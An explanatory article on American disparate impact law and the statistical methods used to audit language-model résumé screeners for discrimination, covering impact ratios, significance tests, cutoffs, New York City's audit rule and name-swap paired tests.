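# Disparate impact testing of language models: outcome rates, name-swap audits, inferred group membership and less discriminatory alternatives

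## What disparate impact is and how it applies to testing a language model

In discrimination law, a neutral rule or tool has a disparate impact when it produces worse outcomes for a protected group without adequate justification. A protected group shares a trait on which the law forbids discrimination, such as race, sex, age or disability. American courts developed the concept in employment cases in the 1970s, and plaintiffs can also invoke it in lending and housing cases. Lawyers, regulators and social scientists have developed statistical and experimental methods for detecting disparate impact. Employers now use language models (the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) to read and score résumés, and researchers have applied these methods to them.

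### Treatment and impact in American law

The main federal statute on job discrimination is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. Its original core prohibits refusing to hire someone "because of" one of those traits. Lawyers call this disparate treatment, which means treating a person differently because of a protected trait. A plaintiff alleging disparate treatment must prove a discriminatory intent or motive, as the U.S. Supreme Court restated in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009).

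Disparate impact entered the law through *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Until 1965, the Duke Power Company restricted Black employees at one North Carolina plant to the Labor Department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job anywhere else in the plant. When it dropped that policy, it required a high school diploma for a transfer out of the department, and soon afterwards let existing employees qualify by passing two general aptitude tests instead. The company applied these requirements equally to both races. But in the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men, and in another case, 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates had passed a set of tests that included the same two. White employees without diplomas who had been hired before the rule were doing the better jobs well.

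The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, and the Supreme Court left that finding in place but still ruled against the company. It held that Congress had outlawed practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", and that good intent did not excuse a requirement that worked as a "built-in headwind" for a minority and had not been shown to relate to the job. The Court still allowed employers to test applicants as strictly as they like, provided the test measures fitness for the job.

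For twenty years disparate impact rested on judicial interpretation alone, and in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989) the U.S. Supreme Court weakened it by holding that an employer need only produce evidence of a business justification, not persuade the court of it. Congress responded with the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which wrote disparate impact into Title VII and restored the earlier meaning of "business necessity" and "job related". The employer must now "demonstrate" the justification, which Title VII defines as meeting the burdens of both production and persuasion. That text remains in force, but federal agencies now reject much of the doctrine, most formally in a Justice Department opinion that Morenoff (2026) dates to June 9, 2026.

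A case under the 1991 text has three steps:

1. The plaintiff shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job related for the position and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another procedure that serves the same legitimate purpose about as well with less disparate impact, which the employer refuses to adopt.

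A disparity alone is therefore not a violation. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) explains that the law forbids only unjustified impact, and that the legal test for an AI system that scores résumés is whether the score measures what the job requires. Burrows chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the statute, from 2021 to 2025.

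The statute normally requires the plaintiff to identify the particular practice that causes the harm, but if the elements of a decision process are "not capable of separation for analysis", the plaintiff may challenge the whole process as one practice. This rule and its exception matter more for language models than they did for diplomas. A model that turns a résumé into a single number seems to fit the exception, though an employer could reply that the instructions, the cutoff score and the human review can be separated well enough to analyze.

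Title VII also limits how an employer can fix a disparity. It forbids adjusting the scores of employment tests, or using different cutoffs, on the basis of race or sex. In *Ricci*, a city threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because too many of the successful candidates were white. The Court held that this was itself disparate treatment unless the city had a "strong basis in evidence" for expecting to lose a disparate impact case. So an employer who finds a disparity in a résumé scorer probably cannot fix it by telling the model to add points for one group.

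### What a tester can observe

In a behavioural evaluation of a language model, the tester submits a fixed set of inputs, records the outputs and compares them, without inspecting the model's internals. Most models generate text partly at random, so the same input can produce different outputs, and a careful tester either runs each input several times or reduces the randomness. This approach suits discrimination law well, because a personnel manager's thoughts can't be inspected directly either, and in *Griggs* the Court said the Act was aimed mainly at the consequences of employment practices.

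Disparate impact law also applies fairly directly to language models when the output is a decision. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues, 2024) considers a model that reads résumés and decides who gets an interview, and concludes that the doctrine covers it like any other screening method. The paper warns that common bias tests can pass a system that then discriminates in use. In one of its case studies, a check that a model performs equally well for each group misses behaviour that leads to the selection of fewer Black and Hispanic candidates than white candidates.

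Much of this trouble arises because researchers test a bare model while employers use a deployed tool. A bare model is the model as its developer supplies it, and researchers typically test it with their own prompts and invented applicants. A deployed tool combines that model with an employer's prompt, a scoring scale, a threshold and perhaps a recruiter who makes the final choice, and it is used on real applicants. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) extends the word "model" to cover the whole system, including human decisions. That is the sensible unit for legal purposes because the whole system selects or rejects people.

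The answer format a tester adds can change the result. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) varied the qualifications on résumés across 56 combinations of job and model. When the models gave scores from 0 to 100, the choice of required qualification made a difference in 39 combinations and the choice of preferred qualification in 27. When the models gave yes-or-no shortlisting decisions, those counts fell to 15 and 1. If yes-or-no answers are this insensitive to qualifications, they may also be insensitive to names, and a tester who relied on them could report no disparity for a tool that in practice ranks people by score.

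Cutoffs matter as much. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) gave the same résumé eight different names and counted how often two versions fell on opposite sides of a cutoff. If *k* of the eight versions reach the cutoff, the share of pairs it splits is *k*(8 − *k*)/28. The same scores can therefore give a share of zero, if all eight versions reach the cutoff, or 16/28 (57%), if only four do. The spread of scores among the name variants also depended on the text being scored, and roughly doubled when the model scored one part of a machine-written summary instead of the résumé.

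*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) points out that a tool has a disparate impact only on a given set of people, so a test's result depends partly on who the applicants are. An undemanding test can also produce equal outcomes. Most of the models in *Beyond the Name* (2026) shortlisted every candidate, which left no disparity to measure.

### A disparity without a name effect

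Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a job, and the employer uses a language model to score their résumés. The model gives lower scores to résumés with gaps between jobs. It advances 60% of applicants without a gap to the interview stage and 10% of those with one. These rates are the same for both groups, and the name on a résumé doesn't affect its score.

Employment gaps, however, are more common in some groups than others. *Quantifying the Impact of Human Capital, Job History, and Language Factors* (2021), a large-scale analysis of résumés, lists maternity leave, medical issues and incarceration among the causes of gaps, and the first two are clearly connected to sex and disability. Suppose 20 applicants in group A and 50 in group B have a gap.

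| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants without a gap | 80, of whom 48 pass | 50, of whom 30 pass |
| Applicants with a gap | 20, of whom 2 pass | 50, of whom 5 pass |
| Selection rate | 50% | 35% |

The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who receive the favourable outcome. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.70, below the 0.8 threshold that American agencies have long used as a rule-of-thumb warning sign.

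A name-swap test of the same tool changes only the name and matching pronouns on a résumé, then scores it again. The résumé gap appears on both copies, so both get the same score. The name effect, the average change in output that the swap causes, is zero for all 200 résumés. A larger sample would give the same result, because the test holds constant the feature that causes the harm. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) describes a similar real case, reported in 2018, in which an Amazon résumé-ranking model had learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". Swapping the name on such a résumé would leave that word in place, so the test would not detect the penalty.

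### A name effect without a disparity

Selection rates can also be equal even when a tool responds to names. Suppose a second employer has 100 applicants from each group. Its tool passes 80% of strong résumés and 20% of weaker ones under a group A name, but only 60% and 10% under a group B name. This year, group A has 50 strong résumés and group B has 80. The tool passes 40 strong and 10 weaker candidates from group A, and 48 strong and 2 weaker candidates from group B. Each group has a selection rate of 50%, so the impact ratio is 1.00.

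A name-swap test reveals the problem. Of the 200 résumés, 118 pass when all have group A names and 85 pass when all have group B names, so the name effect is 16.5 percentage points. Fifty of group B's applicants reached an interview, but 68 would have done so with group A names.

Equal totals do not settle the legal question either. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a state agency's written exam. The state then promoted 22.9% of the Black candidates and 13.5% of the white candidates. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that this favourable "bottom line" was no defence against claims by Black candidates who had failed the exam. The case concerned a neutral exam, not unequal treatment, but the majority's reasoning applies to both. It held that the statute protects individuals, and that treating other members of their group well does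 not make up for discrimination against them. Justice Powell, in dissent, thought the majority had confused two distinct methods of proof. In his view, plaintiffs who use group figures to challenge one stage must let the employer use group figures for the whole process in its defence.

A name-swap test measures treatment and outcome rates measure impact, so neither can replace the other. *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) splits the effect of group membership on a résumé score into a direct effect, an effect through qualifications such as education and experience, and an effect through proxies such as name and address. These effects add up to the total. In the employment-gap example, selection rates differ by 15 points, all through work history and none through the name. In the second example, group B's better qualifications contribute +16.5 points to the difference in selection rates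 and the names contribute −16.5, averaged over the order in which the two are changed, so the total is zero. Outcome rates show only this total, while a name-swap test isolates only the name's contribution to it.

A name effect shows that the model responds to a signal of group membership, but it doesn't show intent by the employer, so the term "disparate treatment" needs some care. Cen and colleagues note that lawyers generally bring disparate impact claims against automated systems because it is hard to ascribe intent to them. They also note that some have begun to argue for treatment claims where a model takes a protected trait as an input or states something like a motive in its written reasoning.

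### Which evaluation informs which step

The relevant evidence for a plaintiff's initial showing is the deployed tool's selection rates for its real applicants. Laufer and colleagues observe that anyone with the tool's decisions and the applicants' group membership can compute these rates, because the calculation doesn't require knowing who would have done the job well. Showing what causes a difference in the rates requires a further experiment. In the employment-gap example, a tester could fill the employment gaps in the same 200 résumés, rescore them and see whether the difference between the groups disappears.

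The employer's justification needs evidence of validity, meaning that the score measures or predicts what the decision is supposed to depend on, such as job performance. Validity is the least studied part of the subject. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found few studies of it, partly because researchers lack large sets of résumés with a known correct ranking. Employers have a related problem, since they never see how the people they rejected would have performed. An employer whose tool penalises employment gaps would have to defend the tool's scores with data on actual workers, not with the model's stated views. All ten models in *BiasLab* (2026) leaned towards the view that candidates with gaps perform as well as others, which *BiasLab* notes research has not established.

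At the third step, the evaluation compares tools. The plaintiff needs a variant, perhaps the same model with a different prompt or without the gap penalty, that shows a smaller disparity and about the same validity on the same applicants. Cen and colleagues represent the case as a point on a chart. The first step establishes how large the disparity is, the second establishes how well the tool performs, and the third determines whether a better point is achievable.

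In this sequence, the name-swap test only provides supporting evidence that names are among the causes of a disparity. It is mainly useful in a disparate treatment claim, where the employer has fewer defences because Title VII does not allow business necessity as a justification for intentional discrimination.

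## Comparing outcome rates between groups

When there are more than two groups, a tester calculates each group's impact ratio by dividing its selection rate by the highest group's rate. The EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines*, an official set of questions and answers, gives the example of an employer who hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. Dividing by the white rate gives impact ratios of 0.85 for Black, 0.80 for Hispanic and 0.75 for American Indian applicants.

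The calculation does not account for who would have done the job well. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) points out that equal ratios do not show that a model assesses qualifications accurately. For example, an employer that chose interviewees by lottery from a large pool of applicants would have impact ratios close to 1.

### The four-fifths rule

The 0.8 threshold comes from the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which the EEOC and other federal agencies adopted in 1978. If the selection rate of any race, sex or ethnic group is less than four-fifths (80%) of the highest group's, the agencies will generally regard this as "evidence of adverse impact". If it is more than four-fifths, they generally will not. The EEOC had proposed rescinding the Guidelines by July 2026, according to the Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines*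 (2026), but the four-fifths rule remains the usual reference point for impact ratios.

The Guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. A smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer's actions discouraged one group from applying. A larger difference may not count if it is based on small numbers and isn't statistically significant, or if a special recruiting programme has made the pool of minority or female candidates unusual. In its questions and answers, the EEOC calls the rule a "rule of thumb" for directing the agencies' attention to serious discrepancies, and says it is neither a legal definition nor permission for 20% discrimination.

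In one of the EEOC's examples, a ban on applicants with arrest records disqualifies 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of everyone else. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, so the impact ratio is 0.94, yet Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be rejected. The agencies would treat this as adverse impact despite the ratio. A language model that selects at least 80% of every group will always satisfy the four-fifths rule, even if everyone it rejects belongs to one group.

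### Ruling out chance

Two groups will rarely have exactly equal selection rates, even if group membership plays no part in the decision. The two-proportion *z* test measures how unusual a given difference would be in that situation. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the selection rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ the numbers of applicants, and *p* the selection rate of both groups combined. Then:

*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

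The denominator is the standard deviation of the difference, which is roughly how large the difference typically is when it is due to chance alone. Chance produces a *z* above 1.96 or below −1.96 about 5% of the time, and statisticians conventionally call a difference that large statistically significant.

American courts also measure disparities in standard deviations. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how a Texas county chose its grand jurors. Mexican-Americans made up 79.1% of the county's population, so a random draw of 870 people would include about 688 of them on average. The actual number was 339. The standard deviation was √(870 × 0.791 × 0.209), or about 12, so the shortfall was about 29 standard deviations. The Court remarked that with large samples, a difference greater than "two or three standard deviations" would make a social scientist suspect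 that the draw was not random. It applied the same standard to teacher hiring later that year, in *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977). The reasoning is the same as in the *z* test above, although that test compares two groups of applicants and these cases compared a count with a known population share.

"Two or three" standard deviations is a wide range. Chance produces a difference of at least two standard deviations about once in 22 draws, and of at least three about once in 370. In *Boykins v. Maggio*, a 1983 jury selection case, a federal appeals court did not find a shortfall of exactly two standard deviations suspect.

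The impact ratio measures the size of a difference and *z* measures how hard it is to attribute to chance, so they can disagree:

| | Small employer | Large employer |
|---|---|---|
| Group A selected | 48 of 120 (40%) | 10,000 of 20,000 (50%) |
| Group B selected | 30 of 100 (30%) | 9,600 of 20,000 (48%) |
| Impact ratio | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| *z* | 1.5 | 4.0 |

The small employer fails the four-fifths rule, but chance alone would produce a difference this large about 12% of the time. With the same selection rates, *z* would reach 2 at around 370 applicants, so it makes sense to keep collecting data. The EEOC chose the ratio as its main test partly because significance tests often miss large, real differences in small samples. When numbers are small, however, it considers enforcement generally inappropriate if selecting one different person would leave the other group with the lower rate. In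 its example, an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.75. One more Black hire in place of a white one would give rates of 20% for Black applicants and 18.75% for white applicants. For the small employer in the table, six selections would have to change before the other group had the lower rate.

The large employer easily satisfies the four-fifths rule, but chance would produce its two-point difference only about once in 16,000 tries. If group B's selection rate had matched group A's, 400 more people in group B would have been selected. Whether that is practically significant is a matter of judgement, and the Guidelines set no numerical threshold. This is likely to be common with language models, because a tool that screens applicants for many employers can make enough decisions for almost any difference to be statistically significant.

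Dividing applicants into more groups brings back the problem of small numbers. New York City requires annual audits of automated hiring tools, with impact ratios for combinations of sex and race as well as for each separately. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) includes a sample audit in which the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, for an impact ratio of 0.789. Selecting one more woman from this group would raise the ratio to 0.90. Every ratio in such a table also depends on the rate of the group with the highest rate. If that group is small, its rate may be high by luck, which lowers the ratios of all the other groups.

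### Scores, rankings and cutoffs

A selection rate requires a decision, but many language-model tools return a score. An employer turns scores into decisions by choosing a cutoff, and the impact ratio depends on that choice. Suppose a model scores 200 applicants from each of two groups on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Cutoff | Group A passing | Group B passing | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 180 (90%) | 178 (89%) | 0.99 |
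| 70 | 150 (75%) | 144 (72%) | 0.96 |
| 80 | 102 (51%) | 98 (49%) | 0.96 |
| 90 | 40 (20%) | 24 (12%) | 0.60 |

An employer who interviews everyone scoring at least 80 satisfies the four-fifths rule. If the employer raises the cutoff to 90, the same scores lead to a violation, and the difference in interview rates is also statistically significant (*z* = 2.2). Saying that the model passes or fails is therefore meaningless without a cutoff.

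Rankings have the same problem, except that the number of interview places sets the cutoff. If the model ranked these 400 people by score, calling the top 200 for interview would give a ratio of 0.96, and calling only the top 64 would give 0.60.

The impact ratio tends to fall as the cutoff rises, even if the difference between the groups is the same all the way up the scale. Suppose both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, with group B's average lower by a fifth of a standard deviation. A cutoff that passes 84% of all applicants gives a ratio of 0.94, one that passes half gives 0.85, and one that passes about 7% gives 0.68. Selective employers are therefore more likely to fail the four-fifths rule than unselective ones using the same tool. A tester who doesn't know the employer's cutoff should report the ratio at several plausible ones.

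### The scoring rate

For tools that score candidates, New York City's rule uses the median score of the whole sample as the cutoff, so the auditor doesn't have to choose one. The auditor calculates each group's scoring rate, which is the share of its members who score above the median. A group's impact ratio is its scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group. In the table above, exactly half of the 400 applicants score at least 80, so these are the applicants above the median. The two groups' scoring rates are 51% and 49%, which gives a ratio of 0.96.

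The scoring rate can be calculated without knowing how employers use a tool, but using it amounts to assuming that every employer selects the top-scoring half of applicants. An employer who interviews only applicants scoring 90 or above would publish a ratio of 0.96, although the ratio of its actual selection rates would be 0.60.

Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, show that equal rates at the median can hide large differences at other cutoffs. In one of their examples, two groups have bell-shaped scores with the same average, 50, but different spreads. Their scoring rates are equal however much the spreads differ. With standard deviations of 6 and 14, for instance, a cutoff of 60 passes about 5% of the narrow group and 24% of the wide one, a ratio of 0.20. A cutoff of 43 disadvantages the wide group instead, passing 69% of it and 88% of the narrow group, a ratio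 of 0.79.

They also found the problem in real data. A recruitment company had trained ten machine-learning models to score candidates from 0 to 100 and used 50 as its cutoff. Filippi and colleagues compared the ratio at that cutoff with the ratio at the median for 77,460 candidates, once by sex and once by ethnicity for each model. In 4 of the 20 comparisons, one ratio breached the four-fifths rule for at least one group and the other did not. In three of those, the breach appeared at the company's cutoff but not at the median.

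Filippi and colleagues propose two alternatives. One averages the impact ratio over every possible share of candidates selected, and the other calculates the proportion of those shares at which the ratio is at least 0.8. Both measures would detect the unequal spreads. But they give equal weight to every share, including those that no employer would use, and Filippi and colleagues acknowledge that realistic weights would improve the measures considerably. If the employer's cutoff is known, the ratio at that cutoff is more informative than any of these summaries.

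Tied scores are also a problem when language models use short scales. Suppose a model gives 20% of applicants the top score of 5, 60% a 4 and the rest something lower. The median is 4, so the scoring rate counts only applicants with a 5, which is the strictest possible cutoff. If more than half received a 5, nobody would be above the median and the ratio would be undefined. Filippi and colleagues' formula also counts people at the median. This makes no difference when scores are finely graded, but in the first example it would count 80% of applicants instead of 20%.

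### Choosing the comparison pool

Parties in court often dispute who belongs in the denominator of a selection rate. In *Hazelwood*, the federal government accused a suburban Missouri school district of discriminating against Black teachers. Over two school years, 15 of the district's 405 new teachers were Black, or 3.7%. The government compared this with the 15.4% of teachers who were Black in St. Louis and the surrounding county. The district wanted to exclude the city because it tried to keep its own teaching staff half Black. Without the city, the figure was 5.7%. At 15.4%, the expected number of Black hires was about 62, and the district fell short by more than six standard deviations. At 5.7%, the expected number was about 23, and the shortfall was less than two standard deviations. The U.S. Supreme Court sent the case back for the trial court to decide which comparison was right.

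The Court did rule out comparing teachers with the district's pupils. It said the general population is a suitable benchmark for hiring truck drivers, because many people can drive a truck or readily learn to, but may show little about jobs that require special qualifications. The Court also said that data on the district's actual applicants would be "very relevant", but the parties disagreed about whether the records could show how many applicants were Black. Justice White, in a concurrence printed with *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), had reservations about the "relative neglect of applicant pool data" in the teacher case.

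For a language model that screens résumés, the natural pool is everyone it screened, and the employer should have a record of them. The pool must include the people the model rejected, because if a recruiter then chooses from the model's shortlist, rates calculated only on that shortlist measure the recruiter's decisions, not the model's. Applicant data leave out people whom a job advertisement or entry requirement deterred from applying, which is why the Guidelines make an exception for employers who discourage applicants. Under the EEOC's definition, people who withdraw voluntarily do not count as applicants when the rates are calculated.

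Limiting the pool to qualified applicants is reasonable if the qualification is plainly necessary, such as a teaching certificate for a teacher. It is misleading if the supposed qualification is the criterion in dispute. In the earlier example of a tool that penalised employment gaps, the impact ratio was 0.70. An employer who counted only people without gaps as qualified would find a 60% selection rate in both groups and a ratio of 1.00, but only because that definition excludes the applicants the tool penalised.

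A benchmark of invented profiles cannot supply an impact ratio for a real employer, because the benchmark's designer decides how qualifications, work histories and writing styles are distributed across groups. Most designers make the groups identical apart from their names, so any difference in selection rates is due to the names. If each group in an invented pool had the same proportion of employment gaps, the gap-penalising tool would have an impact ratio of 1.00 on that pool and 0.70 on the employer's applicants. Making the invented groups different would help only if the differences matched those among the employer's applicants, which the designer could not know without the employer's data. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection allows auditors to use test data only when there are too few real decisions for a statistically significant audit, and the published summary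 must explain how the auditor obtained or generated the test data.

Pooling real decisions from several employers is a better way to deal with small samples. The Guidelines permit evidence from elsewhere if the employers used the procedure "in the same manner in similar circumstances". Two companies that license the same model but write different prompts or set different cutoffs may not meet that condition.

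### Impact ratios on real teaching applications

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, calculated impact ratios from a language model's ratings of real job applicants. They obtained applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district through a public records request and used the 801 that included both a résumé and a recorded video interview. Of these applicants, 67% were women, 45% were Black, 39% were white and 10% were Hispanic. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the job description, the résumé and a transcript of the interview, and asked for a hiring recommendation from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire"). As far as the researchers knew, the district did not use algorithms to evaluate applicants, so the tool and its cutoffs were hypothetical.

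The results changed with the cutoff. When a score of 3 was enough to pass, selection rates were nearly equal across race and gender. At a cutoff of 4, white applicants passed more often than Black and Hispanic applicants, while men and women passed at nearly equal rates. At a cutoff of 5, Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than white applicants, and women more often than men. The estimates at the higher cutoffs were imprecise, and the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, which funded the research, wrote in *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models* that they were too imprecise to support strong conclusions.

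In a supplement to the published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), Gaebler and colleagues extended the calculation to 11 models. The ratios varied substantially across models, largely because some generally scored applicants higher than others did, but almost all the models could violate the four-fifths rule at some cutoff. Claude Instant, an early Anthropic model, gave no Black or Hispanic applicant a 5, so its impact ratio at that cutoff was zero. A ratio of zero can easily occur when a model gives few top scores, so it is weak evidence without the number of white applicants who received a 5.

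The imprecision comes mainly from the small number of people behind each rate. About 80 of the 801 applicants were Hispanic and about 310 were white. Suppose a model gave each applicant in both groups a 20% chance of scoring 5. About 16 Hispanic applicants would receive that score, and four more or fewer would move the ratio by a quarter. Across repeated pools of this size, the Hispanic rate divided by the white rate would fall between roughly 0.6 and 1.6 in 95% of cases. At a lower cutoff that 90% of both groups passed, the range would narrow to between about 0.92 and 1.09. Near-parity at a low cutoff is therefore a fairly secure finding, while a ratio of 0.75 or 1.3 for the top score may be due to chance.

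The detection floor, the smallest difference a test can reliably detect, depends on the selection rate as well as the number of applicants. If the better-off group's selection rate is 90%, a tester needs about 75 applicants per group for an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant result when the true ratio between the groups' rates is 0.8. If that selection rate is 20%, the number needed rises to about 1,450 per group. Few employers receive that many applications from each group for a single job.

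Two other sources of error are smaller but harder to quantify. The applicants did not report their race or gender, so a coder judged both from the interview videos. A second coder checked 50 of them and agreed on 98% of the gender labels and 90% of the race labels. Mislabelling usually makes the groups' rates look more alike than they are. GPT-3.5 and the other models also gave somewhat different scores to the same application on different runs. Averaging several runs would reduce that noise, but not the uncertainty due to differences between applicants, because it would not add any applicants.

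Even a precise ratio would not have shown why the groups' rates differed. Gaebler and colleagues noted that the women and minority applicants in this pool might have been better qualified. When they removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of race and gender, the impact ratios changed relatively little, which suggests that most of whatever disparity existed came from the rest of the application. To isolate the effect of those signs, they used a name-swap test and found slightly higher ratings for women and minority candidates.

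## Paired tests that change only the name

A paired test sends a decision-maker two applications that are identical except for a signal of a protected trait. If the decisions favor one group more often than the other, the signal is the likely cause, because nothing else differs between the applications. Researchers used this method on landlords and employers for decades before they applied it to language models.

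### From housing testers to mailed résumés

In early paired tests, a Black tester and a white tester with matching incomes and family circumstances each visited the same rental agent, asked about the same flat and recorded what the agent offered. Gaebler and colleagues cite a 1979 housing study by Wienk as an example.

No two human testers have the same manner, accent and clothes, so an employer may treat them differently for reasons other than race. Testers also know what the experiment is about, which may affect how they behave. In a correspondence experiment, the researcher sends written applications instead, and so can control every word and assign the name at random. But this method covers only the first stage of hiring, when an employer decides whether to reply.

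The best-known example is Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). They randomly assigned distinctively white or Black names to nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés and sent them in response to job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers. Employers called back about 9.7% of the applicants with white names and 6.5% of those with Black names, so applicants with white names received 50% more callbacks. The gap was similar across occupations, industries and sizes of employer. A better résumé also helped applicants with white names more than those with Black names.

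Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, repeated the experiment on a much larger scale, sending about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) gives the resulting racial gap as 2.1 percentage points, and *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gives it as 1.6 points after adjusting for employer and occupation. The gap varied widely between companies, and the fifth of companies with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the replies that Black applicants lost. The study could compare companies because it sent many applications to each one. An average over many employers or language models can hide both those with the largest gaps and those that treat everyone alike.

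### Building a name-swap test

A human recruiter would notice the same résumé under two names, so these experiments had to send each employer résumés that differed in other ways and rely on random assignment to even out the differences. A language model normally keeps no memory of earlier requests, so a name-swap test can use the same résumé twice and change only the name.

**Base profiles.** The tester starts with a set of applications to put names on. Real applications show what employers actually receive, but they contain other clues to who wrote them. Gaebler and colleagues removed references to husbands, wives, parenthood and ethnic background from their 801 teaching applications, and replaced each applicant's college with one of three large Texas universities, chosen at random. Invented profiles don't need this editing but may be unlike real applications. Gao and colleagues compromised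 by matching constructed work and education histories to 6,006 real job postings. Some profiles, real or invented, need to be near the borderline, because a yes-or-no test can't detect a name effect for a candidate the model accepts under every name.

A good name for a paired test signals the intended group and as little else as possible. Gaebler and colleagues drew 100,000 real names from North Carolina's voter file, trained a statistical model to predict race and gender from them, and kept the 20 full names that most strongly signalled each combination of race and gender. They also asked the language models to state each applicant's race and gender. The answers usually matched the intended group, although some weaker models gave no usable answer. This check matters most when a test finds no difference between groups, because the model might not have inferred the group from the name.

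A name can also suggest age, social class or region. Using many names reduces the influence of any one name's associations, but not the influence of associations that most names in a group share. If most of the Black names on a list suggest a poorer background than the white names do, the test measures the combined effect of race and class. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers inferred class from the names in their study, but this finding may not apply to language models.

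Some testers add a version with no name. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), one Gemini model gave an underqualified candidate lower scores with a Black, Hispanic or white name than with no name. In the same paper, one Claude model gave a well-qualified candidate higher scores with a name from any of the three groups than with no name. A tester who compared only Black names with the nameless version would have mistaken the effect of having a name for an effect of race.

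Each name should appear on many profiles, and each profile should be tested with names from every group. If Emily appeared only on strong résumés and Lakisha only on weak ones, the tester could not tell whether the name or the résumé caused a difference in outcomes. With 500 profiles and 20 names, submitting every combination takes 10,000 requests. If that is too expensive, the tester can assign names to profiles at random.

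An audit can ask the model for a yes-or-no answer, a score, or a choice between two candidates. A score shows differences too small to change a yes-or-no answer. A forced choice can magnify a slight preference because the model cannot rate the candidates equal. It also adds error because models often favour a candidate for being listed first or second, so Bone and colleagues ran every comparison ten times in each order.

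Gao and colleagues set the models' randomness to zero and scored each profile once. This requires few calls, but employers may not use the models that way. Leaving the randomness on doesn't favour either group, but it makes the answers in some pairs differ by chance, so a real effect is harder to detect unless the tester averages several runs.

### Estimating the effect from pairs

Suppose a test has *n* pairs, each consisting of one profile under a name from each of two groups. Let *b* be the number of pairs in which only the first name gets the favourable answer, and *c* the number in which only the second does. In all the other pairs, both versions succeed or both fail, so they add equally to the two groups' selection rates. The difference between those rates is therefore:

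gap = (*b* − *c*)/*n*

If names made no difference, each of the *b* + *c* split pairs would be equally likely to favour either name, like a coin toss. In that many tosses, the number of heads minus the number of tails has a standard deviation of √(*b* + *c*). This gives:

*z* = (*b* − *c*)/√(*b* + *c*)

This is McNemar's test. Suppose that, out of 10,000 pairs, only the first name gets the favourable outcome in 300 and only the second name does in 240. The gap is 60/10,000, or 0.6 percentage points, and *z* is 60/√540, or about 2.6. Chance alone would produce a *z* this far from zero about 1% of the time. A 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from roughly 0.1 to 1.1 points.

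Pairing makes the test far more sensitive because it compares each résumé with itself, which removes the differences in quality between résumés. Suppose about half of all the profiles passed, with selection rates of 50.3% and 49.7%. If the tester had used 10,000 different résumés for each group, the two-proportion test would give a *z* of only 0.85 for the same gap.

The number of split pairs also determines the smallest gap the test can reliably detect. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, the true gap must be about 2.8 × √(*b* + *c*)/*n*. In this example that is 0.65 percentage points, so the test could easily have missed a gap of 0.3 points.

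These formulas assume that the pairs are independent. Gao and colleagues scored four pairs for each job posting, and a model's answers to the same posting are probably similar. They therefore repeated the analysis on random samples of whole postings rather than single pairs, and the main results held. When the outcome is a score, the equivalent method is to average the score differences within pairs and account for repeated use of the same profile.

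### Ten names are a sample of ten

Reusing the same names causes a similar problem that is easier to overlook. Suppose the 10,000 pairs above used only ten names, five from each group, with each name appearing 2,000 times. The tester would know precisely how the model responds to those ten names, but would still have only five examples of how it responds to each group.

Names within a group don't all get the same treatment. Suppose the effects of individual names vary around their group's average with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The average of five names will then typically miss the group's true average by 1/√5, or 0.45 points. The difference between two such averages will typically be off by 0.63 points, which is more than the measured gap of 0.6. Adding this to the uncertainty from the résumés reduces *z* from 2.6 to about 0.9. Sending the same ten names another million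 times would barely change *z*, but using 100 names from each group would raise it to about 2.2.

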